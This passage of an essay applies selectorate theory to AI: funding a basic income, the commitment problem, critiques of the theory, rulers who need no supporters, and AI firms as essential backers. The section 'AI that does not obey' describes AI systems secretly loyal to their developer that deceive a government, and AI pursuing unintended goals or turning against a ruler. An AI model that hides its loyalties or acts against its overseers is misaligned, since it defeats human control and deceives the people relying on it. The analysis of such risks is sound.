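Cheaper public goods can make a large difference in the worked example from the first section. If AI cut the price of public goods (p) from 100 to 10 while private goods cost as much as before, a leader with 1,000 essential supporters would spend about 28% of revenue on public goods instead of 1%, and each dollar would buy ten times as much. With ten supporters, she would still spend only about 0.02%. Cheaper public goods therefore help most where the coalition is small but not tiny. They would help less if AI made private goods cheaper too.

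### Is there enough money to share?

Suppose the American economy stays at about $30 trillion a year, and that 80% of income goes to the owners of capital because machines do most of the work. A 25% tax on that income would raise $6 trillion. Divided equally among 340 million people, the revenue would give each person about $17,600, or $70,600 for a family of four.

The calculation assumes that nobody avoids the tax and that the government pays out all the revenue. The second assumption is generous, since the federal government already spends about $7 trillion a year and would lose much of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it paid out only half, each person would get $8,800. If AI doubled the economy, the original figure would rise to $35,300. Either way, a rich country with a large AI industry could afford to support its people, so the main difficulty is political.

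Countries without such an industry have a harder problem, because the profits may arise where they cannot tax them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, to control a large part of the world's cognitive labour. These companies could pressure a foreign government by cutting off access to their systems. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario.

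### Who could take it back?

A promise to share AI wealth faces a commitment problem, because whoever controls the $6 trillion will later benefit more from using it in other ways. A government that needed the support of half the population could double its supporters' payments by cutting off everyone else, but those supporters would risk being in the excluded half after the next election. A ruler who needed the support of only a million people could give each of them $6 million a year.

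Taxes and cash payments are the easiest arrangement to cancel, because a legislature can normally change both by an ordinary vote. Carvalho argues that elites will have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer depend on workers, and will have reason to undo earlier reforms such as public education. Drago and Laine add that a country paying a basic income from AI taxes might fall behind rivals that invested the money instead. That pressure may be weaker than it sounds, because a $6 trillion programme would take a fifth of the economy, roughly the share rich countries already spend on pensions, health care and other social programmes. But some of that spending now helps pay for itself by keeping workers healthy and productive, and it would do so less if the economy no longer depended on them.

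A public wealth fund separates the investments from the yearly budget, but politicians can still decide who benefits. Norway's fund belongs to the state, and parliament decides how much to spend. The $300,000 per person is an average, and no citizen has an account to draw on. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. The state constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal unless voters approve an amendment, but it doesn't protect the dividend. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017.

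Governments can also buy stakes in companies directly, as the United States did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Such a stake does not entitle citizens to any payment.

Public ownership also carries a risk under selectorate theory. AI profits that flow into a government fund become free resources, and if the coalition later shrank, a ruler who no longer needed the public would control them.

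Giving people shares in their own names would avoid putting all the money in one place. A government that wanted it back would have to take it from millions of owners, who could go to court. The history of oil suggests that this protection has limits. In the 1970s, governments took the assets of large international oil companies despite their contracts and property rights. Companies could also dilute small shareholders by issuing new shares, and people short of money might sell theirs.

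Voluntary promises by companies look even weaker. Drago and Laine recount in The Intelligence Curse that OpenAI originally planned to distribute profits above a set limit to the world if its technology came to make up most of the economy. When they wrote, the company was changing its structure to remove that limit.

Acemoglu and Robinson see democracy as a solution to this problem. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's summary of their account, the rich give the poor political power under threat of revolution because doing so commits the rich to redistribution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this account omits the cheaper option of buying off some of the poor.

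The size of the share may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevent conflict best. A government that no longer feared conflict would have less reason to share the wealth this way, which supports the case in *Position* (2026) for taxing AI early. An early tax would last longer if the same law made it hard to repeal, for example by requiring voters to approve any cut to the payments.

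## Does the theory still work when no human is needed?

Selectorate theory describes governments run by people, and political scientists still disagree about how well it explains even those. If coalition size has little effect on health or economic growth in today's countries, the theory is a poor guide to a state run by AI.

### Coalition size or democracy?

*The Logic of Political Survival* reported that countries with larger winning coalitions (W) grew faster, had healthier people and enjoyed more civil liberties. But democracies tend to have these advantages too, and the book's measure of W correlates closely (0.8) with standard democracy scores. So Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had to show that W matters separately from the rest of democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a mistake in how they tried to show this.

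The usual approach is to put W and the democracy score into the same regression, which attributes the variation they share to neither. The book instead used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, and controlled only for the part they couldn't predict. All the variation that W and democracy shared was then counted as an effect of W. Clarke and Stone prove that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out of the regression.

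Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 of the book's results using the actual scores. In 28 cases the effect of coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in five more it was significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book says the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, an estimate they say is more than four times too high. Coalition size was no longer significantly linked to health spending, and larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending overall. A few results, including those for trade and investment, became stronger.

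In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy that W leaves out. W had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

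The two sides disagree partly about what to control for. W draws on the same ratings as the democracy scores, so controlling for a whole democracy score also removes part of W. Controlling only for the elements of the score that W doesn't use avoids this, but the estimated effect of W then includes any effects its components have by other routes, such as exposing leaders to open competition.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a new measure of W from V-Dem's data. They compared it with eight standard measures of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally predicted policy better, even among dictatorships alone. This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from two of the theory's creators.

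The dispute matters for AI because the argument depends on coalition size itself. If other features of democracy are the main reason leaders serve the public, a leader who no longer needs generals and officials might still do so as long as elections and a free press survive. The older data also provide little evidence about very small coalitions. They give W only five possible values, so they can't distinguish a ruler who needs 1,000 people from one who needs ten.

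Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that the prediction about public goods depends on modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify, a problem that better data would not solve. Without those choices, leaders with large coalitions don't clearly rely on public goods. They may rely more on club goods, which benefit a particular group and exclude everyone else. A clinic that treats only party members is one example. In the worked example, a leader with 10,000 supporters spent heavily on public goods because cash for so many people was expensive. If she could use club goods instead, people outside her coalition might get much less. An elected government funded by AI revenue could then provide for its own voters and neglect everyone else.

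### Dictatorships with the same score

China, Vietnam and North Korea had the same W and S scores for nearly all the years in the original data. Yet China and Vietnam eventually grew rapidly and reduced poverty, while North Korea stayed poor. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, use this contrast to argue that the theory misses much of what matters in dictatorships. The Philippines also had a larger coalition than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but its economy grew more slowly.

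Part of the problem is measuring W and S. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions whether they are useful concepts in countries where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or don't matter. Specialists on China, for instance, disagree about how much influence party elders and the army have over who leads the country. W and S could be even harder to measure in a state run by AI, because its constitution might not show which engineers or companies the ruler couldn't do without.

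Gallagher and Hanson also object to the model's assumption that all supporters want the same things, so that only their number matters. In their account, China's reformers changed who was in the coalition without making it much larger. Provincial officials gained from economic reform and then helped to defend it against hardliners. A V-Dem policy brief reviews research arguing that the diversity of a regime's supporters also affects how long it lasts. A ruler who depended on ten owners of data centres might therefore govern differently from one who depended on ten generals. But China's officials gained from growth that needed millions of workers, while the owners of data centres might gain from growth that needs far fewer.

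The 2008 model also treats public goods as a single quantity, so a ruler who provides more health care must also provide more freedom to organise. Gallagher and Hanson show that China separated the two. State-owned companies laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. When workers protested, the authorities often paid them the wages and pensions they were owed and arrested the organisers. The government also expanded unemployment insurance and income support.

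China's government helped people who had lost their jobs and had no say in choosing its leaders. This is one of the closest parallels to mass automation in the literature on selectorate theory. Gallagher and Hanson attribute such policies to the danger of revolt from people outside the coalition. AI surveillance could reduce that danger. China's economy was also growing fast and still needed workers elsewhere.

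### From one supporter to none

Gallagher and Hanson cite research showing that both the best and the worst economic performances occur in dictatorships. Rulers with small coalitions can evidently choose very different policies. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials might have no coalition at all.

The equations behind the worked example show what happens on the way to that point. As W falls towards zero, K, the factor by which supporters mark up the incumbent's payments, rises towards 1/(1 − δ). The share of revenue she must spend therefore approaches:

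1/K² = (1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9, this is 1%. Supporters value a payment they expect every year ten times as much as a single payment of the same size. Because they value money at √z, a payment one hundredth as large is worth a tenth as much to them, so receiving it every year is worth the same as receiving the full amount once. Less patient supporters cost more, and with δ = 0.5 the leader would have to spend 25% of revenue.

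A leader with one supporter, drawn from a selectorate of 20,000, spends about 1% of revenue, nearly all of it on that person. If the leader needs no supporters, the loyalty condition has no meaning, because it compares what a supporter receives from the incumbent with what a challenger could offer. In the model, a challenger can take office under the existing rules only by winning over at least one member of the incumbent's coalition, so he would have nobody to approach. He might still hack the incumbent's AI systems, but that wouldn't count as taking office under those rules.

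Bueno de Mesquita and Smith list two other threats to leaders, mass movements and foreign enemies. If AI made any revolt certain to fail, the leader would not need to offer people anything to prevent one. Foreign enemies could still threaten her, but she could prepare for them by spending on machines instead of people.

The leader would then have full discretion over her revenue. The theory assumes she wants to control as much money as possible, but it doesn't explain what she wants it for. She might spend it on palaces or hospitals, so the theory no longer predicts that she will neglect the public, but it doesn't predict that she will care for them either.

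Most of this change happens before W reaches zero. In the worked example, a leader with ten supporters already keeps 99% of revenue, and the theory doesn't predict how she will use it. Anyone who concludes that she will neglect the public is also assuming that she doesn't care about them. A leader with 10,000 supporters keeps only 22%, so her character matters much less.

### What an unconstrained ruler might want

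Such a ruler might be less brutal than past dictators. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own power, so a ruler who was certain to keep power forever would have no rational reason to restrict speech or torture dissidents. In the 2008 model, too, a leader gains nothing by restricting a free press if people who organise cannot overthrow her.

Generosity could also become very cheap. The $6 trillion a year in the earlier tax example is a fifth of today's American economy, but would be only 0.2% of one a hundred times larger. A ruler who cared only slightly about other people could make them comfortable at that price.

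80,000 Hours doesn't find the hopeful arguments compelling, because cruelty need not be rational and can come from spite or fanatical beliefs. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Oil states also give some reason for doubt, since their rulers may restrict the press even when they don't fear a revolt. A ruler might also be secure but not believe it.

The way people reach such a position matters too. 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, though it allows that someone might take power reluctantly to prevent a worse outcome. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that a person who used AI to take over the world could plausibly do more harm than an AI that took over by itself, partly because current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. It accepts that future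 models may be less so, because more of their training will aim at economically useful work.

Even a kind ruler could change her mind, and nobody could hold her to her promises. In the past, death has at least limited how long one person could impose their views on a country. China's market reforms, for example, began after Mao died. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values permanently, which would remove that chance to change course.

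### New essential supporters

A ruler may always need some supporters, because AI systems need chips, electricity, maintenance and updates, and the people who provide these could refuse to continue. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments might mostly cater to huge AI companies if those companies supplied most government revenue.

It illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which provides the security systems and AI advisers for a powerful US government council. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and subtly favour its interests. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. In selectorate terms, Apex has become an essential supporter.

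The price of such support depends on how easily the ruler could find it elsewhere. Suppose a ruler needs exactly one AI company and receives $6 trillion a year. The equations from the worked example, again with δ = 0.9 and p = 100, give these results:

| Companies able to do the job (S) | Share of revenue the ruler must spend | Payment to the company | Spending on public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
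| 1 | 100% | $5.9 trillion | $59 billion |
| 2 | 3.3% | $200 billion | $66 million |
| 10 | 1.2% | $73 billion | $9 million |

If only one company can do the job, any challenger will need it permanently, so the company risks nothing by changing sides. The ruler must spend everything to match the challenger's offer, and one might reasonably call the company the real ruler. A second company removes most of that power, because a company that defects then has only an even chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition. Rulers therefore have a strong reason to keep several AI companies in business. The public gets little in any of these cases, because replacing the coalition's generals and officials with a company doesn't bring voters into it.

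Suppliers would also differ in how quickly they could hurt a ruler. People who operate the AI systems might be able to shut them down at once. A chip maker could stop new deliveries, but the chips already in use would keep working. AI might eventually take over both jobs, and the ruler would then no longer need these supporters. Some important suppliers, such as chip makers, may also be abroad, and the theory has no obvious place for them because it draws the winning coalition from a country's own residents.

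### AI that does not obey

A ruler without human supporters is in control only if her machines do what she wants. 80,000 Hours describes how a developer might train AI systems that appear to serve a government but are secretly loyal to the developer. These systems could pass this loyalty to the next generation of AI. If the developer were far ahead of everyone else, outsiders might be unable to detect the secret loyalty. A ruler who believed she needed nobody would then depend on the developer without knowing it.

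AI systems might also pursue goals that nobody intended. Like members of the winning coalition, they could then withhold cooperation that the ruler needs. But the theory assumes that supporters want private goods, such as money, and public goods, such as hospitals, and that they fear losing their place in the coalition. An AI system might not want either kind of good. Thousands of copies of the same system might also turn against the ruler at once. If no person could control these systems, there would be no human leader whose behavior the theory could explain.

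Some people could remain essential if a ruler doubted that AI systems would obey. The ruler might keep human officers who could switch the systems off, and would then have to keep those officers loyal. The ruler would need them less as developers got better at making AI obey its owner.

### How much human work has AI replaced?

As of late 2026, governments still depend on people. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above trend.

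The losses are easier to see in particular occupations. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023.

AI's abilities have grown much faster than these job losses. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated the length of mostly software-based tasks that AI models complete half the time. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026 the figure was up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

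Employment figures are a better guide to a government's tax revenue than to the size of its winning coalition. Call centres could close without making any leader less dependent on voters or soldiers. A dictator could automate the army and secret police with little effect on the unemployment rate, because those forces employ a small part of the workforce.

Forecasts leave it uncertain when a ruler could do without people. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. The survey's corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2116.
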